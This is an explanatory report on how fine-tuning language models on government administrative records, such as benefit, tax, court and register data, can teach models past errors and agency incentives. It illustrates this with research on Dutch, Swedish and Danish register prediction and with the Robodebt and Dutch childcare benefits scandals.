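# Alignment risks of fine-tuning models on administrative state records

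## What are administrative records, and how is a model fine-tuned on them?

Administrative records are the information that public bodies keep to do their work, such as tax returns, benefit files, visa decisions and judgments. They cover nearly everyone. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, holds basic details such as name, address and date of birth for everyone with a National Insurance number, according to its *Personal information charter*. It holds much more about anyone who has claimed a benefit. Some records are kept in registers, which are structured datasets that cover a whole population, such as all residents or all jobs. The rest are kept in case files, which contain the forms, notes, evidence and reasons from one person's claim, application or trial.

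A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, uses "fine-tuning" to mean further training on a smaller dataset to improve the model at specific tasks. An agency can fine-tune a model on its own files to predict outcomes, draft decisions or advise staff.

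The alignment risk is that the model can learn more than the task. Past files reflect the agency's targets and its officials' mistakes, and they are full of private details. Fine-tuning on narrow data also sometimes changes how a model behaves on other tasks. Few researchers have directly tested language models trained on state records, so most of the evidence comes from simpler risk models trained on past cases and from fine-tuning experiments with other data.

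### What the files contain

For training purposes it matters less which ministry a record comes from than how each entry got into it.

People report many of the facts in administrative records themselves, on returns and application forms, and other parties report facts about them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps these two kinds of report separate. Its *Transcript types for individuals and ways to order them* lists one transcript of the return as filed, another that includes later changes to the account, and a third built from the forms that employers and others send in. One person's tax year can therefore exist in several versions. The IRS also provides a letter stating that it has processed no return for the year, but the letter does not indicate whether the person had to file one. A model trained on such missing returns could not tell a tax evader from someone with nothing to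 declare.

Officials add their own observations to the records. A US immigration file can hold interview transcripts, fingerprints, arrest and investigation reports and the results of social media searches, alongside the applicant's own forms and certificates. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2017) lists commercial data aggregators and complaints from the public among the sources. Officials observe far more systematically in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, where state agencies recheck a random sample of about 50,000 households a year and the US Department of Agriculture double-checks about 25,000 of those cases (USDA, 2023). The reviewer's form, USDA's *Form FNS-380-1*, has fields for the nature, cause and amount of each error and for how the reviewer discovered and verified it. Because the sample is random, the findings describe the whole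 caseload. When an agency instead checks cases because it suspects a problem, it learns outcomes only for the cases it chose to examine, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Administrative files also record decisions, such as awards, refusals and criminal sentences. They often preserve the result better than the reasoning. For example, the Department of Homeland Security notes that the official immigration file leaves out some data on how cases were processed and decided.

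Some decisions are later overturned. According to the government release *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*, the share of asylum claims granted protection or other leave was 8 to 29 percentage points higher after appeals and reconsiderations than at the first decision, for every year of claim from 2007 to 2022. Many social security decisions in Britain are also changed on appeal. *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025* gives 22,000 completed cases for the quarter, with 66% cleared at a hearing and 58% of those revised in the claimant's favour. People who appeal and persist to a hearing are not typical claimants, so the 58% doesn't estimate how often the department errs. Still, it amounts to roughly 8,400 decisions in three months that the state itself has revised. An agency that trains a model on first decisions without the appeal outcomes would teach it the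 original versions of those decisions.

Agencies create these records to run programmes, and any description of the world is at best a side effect. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation uses the word "by-product" in *Administrative data (part 1)*. In May 2016, for example, Newcastle upon Tyne was among the first places to get the full version of Universal Credit, a benefit that requires a wider group of claimants to look for work than the one it replaced. Recorded claimant unemployment rose sharply, irrespective of the local labour market, according to DWP's *Alternative Claimant Count statistics January 2013 to May 2022* (2022). A model trained on the raw counts would learn that Newcastle's economy had worsened.

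Gaps in the records also reflect operational needs. *Data First* (2025), the Ministry of Justice's guide to its linked court, prison and probation data for England and Wales, warns that many judgments and much evidence exist only on paper in local courts, and that the ministry holds little data on alleged offences that never reach a court. The court databases don't share a reliable identifier for each person, so software links records by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. The software sometimes links records belonging to two different people, and sometimes fails to link records belonging to the same person, especially someone who has changed names and moved often.

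Deletion rules also affect which records are available for training. In its *Information Management Standard*, DWP (2026) tells staff to keep papers that influenced a decision, usually for 24 months, and other papers for four weeks. Active claims, fraud investigations, debts and appeals extend the period. The older files still available for training would therefore disproportionately involve long-running claims and people in dispute with the department, though this is an inference from the rules and nobody seems to have measured it.

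### From a file to a change in the weights

To fine-tune a model on administrative records, someone first writes each record out as text and splits it into a prompt and an answer. The answer is the label, which the model learns to reproduce.

In this invented example, a benefit is closed to anyone with savings above £16,000. The prompt contains the instruction "Decide this claim" and the facts that the claimant is a single parent with two children, earns £900 a month and has £17,200 in savings. The label is the official's decision, "Refused: savings over limit". The model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For simplicity, this example treats each of the label's four words as one token and ignores the colon.

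At each position the model gives a probability to every token it might produce next. Training compares those probabilities with the label. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes the usual method, supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the instruction and the input:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log f_\theta(y_j \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

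Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. I is the instruction, x is the facts of the claim, and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. The function f gives the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

Suppose that before training, the model gives "Refused" a probability of 0.20. Given the correct earlier words each time, it then gives "savings" 0.50, "over" 0.80 and "limit" 0.90. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their sum, about 2.63. Most of the loss comes from "Refused", because the model gave other words a combined probability of 0.80.

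The training program next calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The weights θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the size of the step. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the label. If the model had given "Granted" a probability of 0.70 for the first word, the derivative would be +0.70 for "Granted" and −0.80 for "Refused", so the step would raise the score of "Refused" and lower that of "Granted" by almost as much. If after several passes the four probabilities stand at 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the loss has fallen to 0.89.

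The formula does not include the law. If the official misread the bank statement and a tribunal later reversed the refusal, the loss on this record is still 2.63 and the weights move in the same direction. Over many files with the same facts, the loss is lowest when the model's probability of "Refused" equals the share that officials refused. According to Stanford RegLab, one US state agency claimed that its benefits system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If the system learned from past cases, it learned how officials had applied the rules, which may differ from the rules themselves.

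*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* also covers causal language-modelling fine-tuning, which applies the loss to the whole text, so the model is trained to produce the claimant's details as well as the decision. The label can also be written by another model instead of an official. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), general-purpose models such as GPT-4 wrote most of the datasets used to fine-tune legal models, with court case documents as one of five kinds of source material. A model trained on such data may pick up patterns from the model that wrote its answers as well as from the courts.

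### Looking records up instead

An agency can also use its records without training a model on them. In a retrieval system, software searches the database when an official asks a question and copies the relevant records into the prompt. The model uses those records to answer, and its weights do not change. The legal scholar Pesch (2025) writes in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* that most existing models do not carry information from a prompt into other sessions, whereas training can store it reproducibly in the parameters, which is called memorization.

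When an official corrects a claimant's savings in the database, a retrieval system can use the new figure in its next answer, and once DWP deletes a file after 24 months, the search no longer finds it. Neither change alters a model fine-tuned on the file the year before. Retrieval also lets the agency check who is asking before it releases a record, while a fine-tuned model has one set of weights for every user. However, a system that retrieves old refusals as examples can still copy their mistakes.

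### Scoring, drafting and advising

The agency's intended use of the model determines what goes into the answer slot, and therefore the quantity the model learns to predict (the target).

For scoring, the model's answer can be a single word, such as "fraud" or "correct". The probability of that word serves as a risk score, which is used to rank people by their predicted chance of fraud, error or reoffending. Staff then investigate the people ranked highest. DWP states that it uses AI to help detect fraud and error, but not to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment.

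A model fine-tuned for drafting is trained to produce the whole decision letter. In the process Pesch describes for building permits, the applicant submits standardised documents electronically, and the authority's system feeds them to the model. The model drafts a complete decision with reasons, which an official checks and then issues, alters or replaces. A separate component can decide whether to grant the permit and leave the model to write the explanation, or the model can write freely and so decide the outcome itself. Pesch argues that both designs need training on real past decisions, because no one has established that synthetic ones would be adequate and effective anonymisation is not yet possible with reasonable effort.

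Drafting is harder than scoring in one respect, because the law requires reasons. In Pesch's example, a data protection authority fines a company for processing data without a legal basis. The consent the company relied on was invalid because it had used a pre-ticked box. A language model works from correlations between words in earlier decisions, so its draft can give this chain of reasons even if something else in the file determined the outcome.

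For a model that advises, the answer is a reply to a member of staff, such as a summary of the file or a list of missing evidence. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, treats summarising and decision-making as separate uses within the same family of tasks, but the two overlap. The official still makes the decision, but a summary that omits the claimant's explanation may effectively determine it.

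### Whose intentions?

Developers usually use "alignment" to mean technical measures that, for example, make a model reject requests that could lead to harm, as in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Casework needs a broader definition, so alignment here means how closely the outputs that training has made likely match the intentions of the model's users and the people it affects, and the intent of the law.

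Those intentions can conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose that £2,000 of the parent's £17,200 belongs to her mother. The legislature meant to limit the claimant's own savings, so by its intention she qualifies. The agency also wants the law applied, but it has a backlog and a budget. Her caseworker wants a decision that will survive review, and has other files waiting. The claimant wants the right payment, reasons she can contest, and her family's finances kept out of the model's answers about other people. If hurried caseworkers seldom asked whose money it was, a model fine-tuned on their refusals would learn to refuse similar claims without asking. It would closely match past practice without doing what the legislature intended or what the claimant wants.

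Ready-made tests for this kind of alignment are scarce. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It found no benchmark that was at once realistic, specific to the public sector, based on whole processes and scored on what public bodies need. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) compares more than 30 models for Dutch government use, and calls it a largely open question which models align with governmental values in local languages.

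### Counting the errors

For scoring there is at least a standard way to count mistakes. An agency sets a threshold and flags everyone whose risk score exceeds it. Each claim is in fact right or wrong, and the model flags it or does not. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
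| Claim is right | 950 (false positives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of wrong claims that the model flags (400 out of 500, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of people who did nothing wrong whom the model flags (950 out of 9,500, or 10%). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong (950 out of 1,350, or about 70%).

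The system flags only one honest claimant in ten, but seven in ten of the people it flags are honest, because honest claimants greatly outnumber the rest. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were wrong and the model had the same error rates, it would flag 1,600 wrong claims and 800 correct ones, and the false discovery rate would fall to one in three.

Agencies often lack the information needed to fill in the table. An agency that investigates only flagged claims can work out its false discovery rate if its investigators reach the right conclusions. It cannot tell the 100 missed cases from the 8,550 honest ones, so it cannot work out the other two rates unless it also checks a random sample, as the SNAP reviewers do.

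## Who has trained language models on state records, and what did they gain?

In the most fully documented case, a team based mainly at Princeton University fine-tuned a language model on Dutch population registers in 2024 to predict who would have a child. The model did much better than a simple demographic formula but slightly worse than an older kind of machine learning. Most of its accuracy came from the older method's prediction, which the team had included in the model's inputs. Other researchers have trained models on Swedish and Danish registers. Chinese courts and agencies have announced language models for their own work but have disclosed little about the training.

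### From a register row to a sentence

Registers consist mostly of codes and dates. In the Dutch household register, each row covers one period that one person spent in one household. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, describe software that looks up the codes and writes the row out in words. Their example is a man called Johan:

| Field | Value in the register | Meaning in words |
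|---|---|---|
| Household type | 3 | Unmarried couple with children |
| Role in household | 1 | Parent |
| Start and end | 05-01-2019, 02-05-2020 | 5 January 2019 to 2 May 2020 |
| Other members | Mary, Anne | Mary and Anne |

The software uses these pieces to write that Johan lived with Mary and Anne between those dates as a parent in an unmarried couple with children. It writes a sentence for each of his other rows in the same way and puts the sentences in order to form his "book of life". The names are illustrative, since Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, removes direct identifiers before researchers see the data.

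Users of the software choose which registers to use, which other people to include, and how to order and word the entries. The simplest books gave only a person's sex and year of birth, and the software wrote about 200 a second. The richest added household members with their birth years, recent addresses and a full employment history, and the software wrote about 20 a second. In under four months, the team produced over 100 million books about 4 million people, or roughly 25 versions of each life. A person's details can appear in a relative's book as well as their own, which matters for privacy attacks.

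Text can hold details that are awkward to put in a table. Most statistical models need one row per person and the same columns for everybody, so someone has to decide how to fit Johan's separation, his time alone and his later marriage into those columns. The ready-made table that the team received kept only each person's household type at the end of 2019 and 2020. The books left a lot out too. To save computing time, the team limited them to about 1,000 tokens, or three pages. The version used for the final predictions contained basic demographic facts, the latest household and the last ten addresses, but nothing about jobs.

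### Predicting births

The team built its model for a competition called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands). *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Entrants used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. The organisers split the population of about 5.9 million by household, gave entrants the outcomes for roughly 4 million people and tested the models on about a million others. Twelve teams submitted 11 models based on the registers. In a separate part of the competition, 41 teams worked with a survey panel in which only 1,382 people had known outcomes.

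The Princeton team chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta lets anyone download. The science writer Ananthaswamy explains in *The Book of Life* that the registers could not leave Statistics Netherlands' secure computers, so the team had to run a model there. That ruled out the largest commercial models, which run on their owners' servers.

PreFer scored entries by F1. It combines recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, with precision, the share of flagged people who did have a child. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

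$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, precision was about 30% and recall 80%, so F1 would be 0.43. The formula does not count the 8,550 honest claimants whom the system did not flag.

The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59, with 55% precision and 64% recall. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small flowcharts, and about 100 hand-picked variables. The fine-tuned language model scored 0.57. A logistic regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.19. The gap between the regression and the other two models is probably exaggerated, because the organisers had the regression flag only people with a predicted chance above 50%, while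 the two leading teams tuned their thresholds to raise F1.

Even 0.57 overstates what the language model learned from people's histories. In the submitted version, each book included a short phrase giving a boosted-tree model's predicted probability of a birth. Sivak and colleagues report that the team attributes the score mainly to that phrase, and that a version without it did worse in the team's own tests. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* (Satish, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that books without the tree predictions beat a simple demographic benchmark and that adding the predictions improved the results. The winning model's probabilities scored 0.59 on their own, but 0.50 when another entry put them into the books and passed them through the language model.

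Some of the 2020 household data also reflected births in early 2021, which the models were meant to predict, because Statistics Netherlands is more likely to list an unmarried couple as living together in 2020 if they later had a child together. When the organisers removed everyone who might have been affected, the language model's score fell to 0.54 and the winner's to 0.58. The organisers could not tell how much of the fall came from removing this leak, because couples may be easier to predict than other people. An agency could easily make the same mistake with its own files, since officials often update a record after learning how a case turned out.

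The Princeton researchers think larger models, longer books and more computing power could improve their result. Llama 3.1 8B was small even in 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the result doesn't show the limit of the method. But the registers themselves may have been the constraint, because very different methods in the competition got similar scores, and the top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

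The registers don't record what people intend to do. In the survey part of PreFer, a regression using only people's stated plans for children reached an F1 of 0.64, and the best survey model reached 0.76. A larger share of the survey sample had children, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, and adjusting for this lowered the best score to between 0.63 and 0.68. Still, a model trained on roughly a thousand survey respondents did at least as well as one trained on the records of 4 million people.

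Some of the remaining error is chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, and estimated that even a model with perfect knowledge of people's plans would score only 0.88 to 0.96 on the register population. Other life outcomes are also hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) compares hundreds of them in one survey and reports that most were not very predictable, and that the best models did little better than an extremely simple benchmark.

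### How many people's records does a model need?

The PreFer organisers retrained the winning tree model on samples of different sizes. With a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 was 0.50. The score rose with sample size, but very little beyond about 100,000 people, or 2.5% of the records available. An agency would therefore struggle to justify training on everyone's files on grounds of accuracy alone, at least for a prediction like this one.

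That finding has limits. Nobody plotted the same curve for the language model. Births are also fairly common. About 15% of the register population had a child in the period, so 100,000 people supplied around 15,000 examples. If one claimant in 200 commits fraud, the same number of people would supply only 500. The best-performing model also used facts about partners and relatives, so training it on 100,000 people still meant looking up the records of many others.

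In one of the organisers' experiments, training on the full population did give a better result. They fed predictions from register models into the best survey model, using only variables that both datasets shared. Register models trained on 1,600, 50,000 or 500,000 people brought no improvement, while one trained on about 4 million raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.65. The test group had fewer than 400 people, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

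### Sweden, Denmark and a German survey

In *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025) used models to predict whether someone would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017. Performance in their early trials also stopped improving as the sample grew, before it reached 500,000 people, so they trained on records for 1 million of the 6.99 million people available.

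Sweden's national statistics office revised its industry codes in 2007, so "network operation" became "wired telecommunications activities" and got a new number. In a table of register data, the old and new codes appear as unrelated categories. Text is well suited to this problem because a model already trained on the language has some chance of recognizing that the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

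Stark and colleagues found a modest gain from using a language model. They measured average precision across all possible thresholds, a metric on which random guessing would score 0.136, the share of people who moved. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, scored 0.467, while a logistic regression that used word frequencies in the same texts scored 0.409. The researchers updated only about a quarter of Qwen's weights and trained each model once. They did not compare either model with boosted trees, the method that won PreFer.

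Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a Danish model called life2vec from scratch on labour and health registers covering about 6 million people from 2008 to 2015. Instead of ordinary language, the model uses an invented vocabulary in which each diagnosis, occupation, industry, place and income level is a token, and each event in a life is a short string of tokens. The model first learned to fill in hidden tokens and to recognise whether events were in the right order. The researchers then trained it to predict particular outcomes.

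For people aged 30 to 55, life2vec predicted who would die within four years with a score of 0.41, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That was 11% better than the best of the alternatives tested, which were life tables, logistic regression and two other kinds of neural network, but again not boosted trees. A PreFer team built a similar model from about 19 million Dutch life sequences, and it scored 0.57, the same as the language model and just behind the trees. However, life2vec had data on diagnoses, while the Dutch organisers had withheld medical data as too sensitive.

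Savcisens and colleagues also found that the model had arranged 100 income levels in the correct order, although each began as an arbitrary token. When they trained it to predict answers to four personality questions, such as whether someone likes to speak for a group, it beat a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. A model trained on work and health records can therefore hold information about people that no agency recorded.

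The strongest result for a fine-tuned language model comes from a survey, where people volunteer their answers. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel. Given part of a person's history, the model predicted the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for boosted trees. It predicted both the event and the person's age at the time correctly in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0% for boosted trees. The language model's advantage was therefore mostly in timing, which PreFer's yes-or-no question did not test.

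LifeSentence can also generate the rest of a life from a partial history. The lives it generated reproduced the gender wage gap and the fall in mothers' earnings after childbirth, although Liu and colleagues had not explicitly trained it on either pattern. These patterns are useful to a sociologist studying inequality, but in a model that advises on benefit claims, they could become assumptions about a particular woman's likely earnings.

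None of these research models is used to make decisions about people, and Ananthaswamy reports that Dutch law forbids using predictions from the register data in real life. The models were trained on structured registers or survey answers, whereas case notes, such as those researchers have taken from homelessness services, contain caseworkers' own judgements.

### Models that courts and agencies build for themselves

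China's Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, a language model developed by the People's Court Press, in November 2024. The press's editor-in-chief, Yu Maoyu, says in Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024) that Faxin was pre-trained on legal data and has a database of 320 million judgments, cases, articles and other documents. Yu also mentions a search system built on the model, so some of these documents may be there for search rather than training. The developer has not disclosed how many were used in training.

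The legal scholar Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, traces Faxin's training data to four databases. The largest is China Judgements Online, with almost 160 million decisions. Another is an internal service that gives court staff guidance on applying the law, so the model may have learned the courts' working advice as well as their published rulings. The press advertises a model that "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". Faxin could therefore match its owner's intentions very closely, but that would offer little reassurance to a litigant whose interests differ from the state's.

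How the court tested Faxin is unclear. Sprick instead uses LawBench, a set of tests for Chinese legal models, which has no published result for Faxin. The models tested on it were good at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing the right articles of law or applying them. This is roughly what one would expect if they had learned the usual outcomes of cases better than the legal reasons for them, although LawBench doesn't test that explanation directly.

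The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court completed its own AI system in June 2024. The Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet on Shenzhen's use of AI in government, reports that the system covers 85 steps in civil, administrative and criminal cases. The judge chooses the outcome, and the system drafts a judgment to fit. By March 2025 it had helped write 160,000 judgments. The court calls the model specific to its field, but neither that label nor the fact sheet establishes whether the court trained the weights on its own files. The system also contains adjudication rules that people wrote.

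The court's reported gains are mainly in speed. Cases closed 38 days sooner on average and the appeal rate fell by 24%, according to the fact sheet. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system. Fewer appeals might mean that judgments improved or that people expect to lose on appeal. None of these figures measures whether the drafts were right.

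The plainest statement about training on administrative case files comes from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), which works with the city's justice bureau. SRIBD's *Enforcement Model*, an undated project description, presents a language model trained on extensive historical enforcement data. Officials upload the evidence and the details of the people involved, and the model drafts the enforcement documents. Some of what the project description covers is still planned, and it includes no test results.

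Elsewhere in Shenzhen, Futian district has collected 120 million government records covering about ten years and built a database of policies, guides and past cases for its model to "learn" from, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat. "Learn" here could mean either fine-tuning or retrieval. The city's public assistant probably uses retrieval. It runs on the Chinese model DeepSeek and draws on a database of more than 90,000 policy documents and 680,000 questions and answers, rather than case files about individuals.

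Comparable statements from tax offices and immigration services, and from courts in Brazil, Europe and the United States, are hard to find. Some of these bodies may prefer retrieval to training, and others may have trained models without publishing the details. An announcement that an agency's AI "uses" its records could mean either. To settle the question, the agency would have to disclose which model it started from, whether it changed the weights, and which files it trained on.

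## How do an agency's incentives get into its records?

Pressure to save money or clear a backlog changes which cases an agency opens, what proof it demands and how quickly it decides. The files record the decisions but not the pressure behind them. In Australia, a programme meant to supply most of a A$1.7 billion saving produced unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The Dutch tax administration reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit from parents over small gaps in their paperwork. In Michigan, a computer system made tens of thousands of fraud findings, most of them wrong. None of these programmes involved a language model, but each left behind a large set of official decisions that an agency would use as labels if it fine-tuned a model today.

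### How a target becomes an entry in a file

In the earlier invented example, some of the single parent's savings belonged to her mother. Suppose the parent's caseworker has to finish twelve claims a day. Refusing the claim takes ten minutes, while checking whose money it is means writing to the parent, waiting for a reply and reopening the file. The caseworker refuses the claim and records "Refused: savings over limit", without mentioning the daily target.

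Savings targets influence which cases an agency investigates. Staff who have to recover money look for people the agency has overpaid, and hardly anyone looks for people it has underpaid. Overpayments will then dominate the investigation files even if underpayments are just as common.

The burden of proof determines how an agency treats a claimant who doesn't reply. An unanswered letter creates a debt if the claimant has to disprove an overpayment, but changes nothing if the agency has to prove it. A short deadline makes it more likely that the letter will go unanswered. The claimant may have moved house, been in hospital or lost her payslips from six years ago, but the debt looks the same in each case.

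The codes available to staff also affect what the records show. If an agency has a single code for "incorrect declaration", someone who misread a form gets the same label as someone who claimed for a child who doesn't exist.

Finally, some people never apply or never appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of those claimants appeal, and 60 win. The files then contain 60 acknowledged mistakes and 940 wrongful refusals that look sound. People who were discouraged from applying don't appear at all.

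### Robodebt: dividing by 26

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt-recovery programme that became known as Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), software took a person's annual employment income from the tax office and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded repayment.

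Robodebt involved no learned model of any kind. It matched two sets of records and did a division.

The division gave wrong results because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose, in a simplified example, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings.

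| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | (no claim) | A$50 |

On averaged earnings, the benefit should have fallen by half of A$900, or A$450. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment is

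$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 5850$$

She owes nothing, but the programme would ask her for A$5,850 unless she could produce evidence of her earnings, possibly from several years earlier, since the reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

Averaging would not harm someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but few claimants did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, summarises the department's data in Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Of those with variable income, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit the debts were unlawful, had worked full-time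 for six months and then become a student, much like the woman in the example.

### The savings behind the debts

The pressure for savings came from the top. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the latest compensation, quotes from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. The government expected its 2015 package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The responsible minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commission found that this pressure spread down through management. Ministers often mentioned innocent mistakes alongside fraud without distinguishing the two. The evidence before the commission was that there was very little welfare fraud, according to a summary of its report released by Australia's foreign ministry,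 DFAT.

Officials knew of the legal problem before the programme started. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that income assessment would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the programme complied with the law, and the programme continued for another two and a half years.

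The government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts, about A$4,100 per person, and recovered roughly A$751 million from 381,000 people. Nearly nine in ten of those affected paid something. Their payments don't show that the debts were real, though anyone analysing the files could easily read them that way. Beach describes how the department also took money out of benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. Many others paid because they believed the letter. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians* describes thousands who never challenged their debts because they didn't imagine the agency could be so wrong.

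The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his response, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### What happened to the false debts

It took a court case for Australia to correct these debts. The government promised to withdraw every debt based on averaging and refund the money. By June 2021 it had returned A$707.9 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court declared that decisions relying solely on averaging were invalid. The government also paid A$112 million to settle the class action.

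Documents that came out through the Royal Commission then led to the case being reopened. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, and the class actions have brought the programme's cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September the government expected payments to start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

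Cancelling a debt doesn't necessarily make the file safe to train on. It is unclear whether the department removed the original demands and notes, or only set the balance to zero. If the demand stays in the file and someone uses it as a label, the model still learns to produce it. Averaging would also be unusually easy to learn. When officials make scattered mistakes, the errors partly cancel out over many files, but the Robodebt software made the same mistake every time, so dividing by 26 would best predict the label. This is an inference from how training works, and no one appears to have published a test of a language model trained on Robodebt files.

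A training team also could not throw out every debt from those years. The 2021 class action covered about 648,000 people. The Federal Court of Australia found that, for roughly 202,000 of them, the department had assessed the debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. Some of these people had first received an averaged debt, which the department later recalculated. To separate sound debts from unsound ones, the team would need a record of how the department had worked out each person's income.

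The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency stop markers of a claimant's vulnerability from expiring automatically, and that it contact the person before removing one. When a marker expires automatically, the file of someone who is still seriously ill can look like the file of someone who has recovered.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch childcare benefit covers much of the cost of a nursery or childminder, and parents pay the rest. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance and checks the paperwork later. For years, the administration reclaimed the entire year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share.

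Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit pays €11,000 and a mother can prove she paid only €800 of her own €1,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax administration would reclaim the full €11,000, whereas under a proportionate rule it would accept costs of €11,800 and reclaim about €183. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax administration could reclaim a proportionate amount.

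Incentives entered the records in several ways. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), describes political pressure to crack down after a benefits fraud scandal in 2013, and an expectation that anti-fraud work would pay for itself through the money it recovered. Officials also put many parents into a category called "intent or gross negligence", often without examining what the parents had intended. This shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. The government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021.

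The tax administration also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), from 2013 to 2020. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that it included people's nationality, donations to mosques and notes about a "non-western appearance". An entry on such a list reflects someone's suspicion, but in a database it can look much like a finding. Van Schie and colleagues argue that Dutch risk systems carried forward older institutional prejudices about who deserves welfare.

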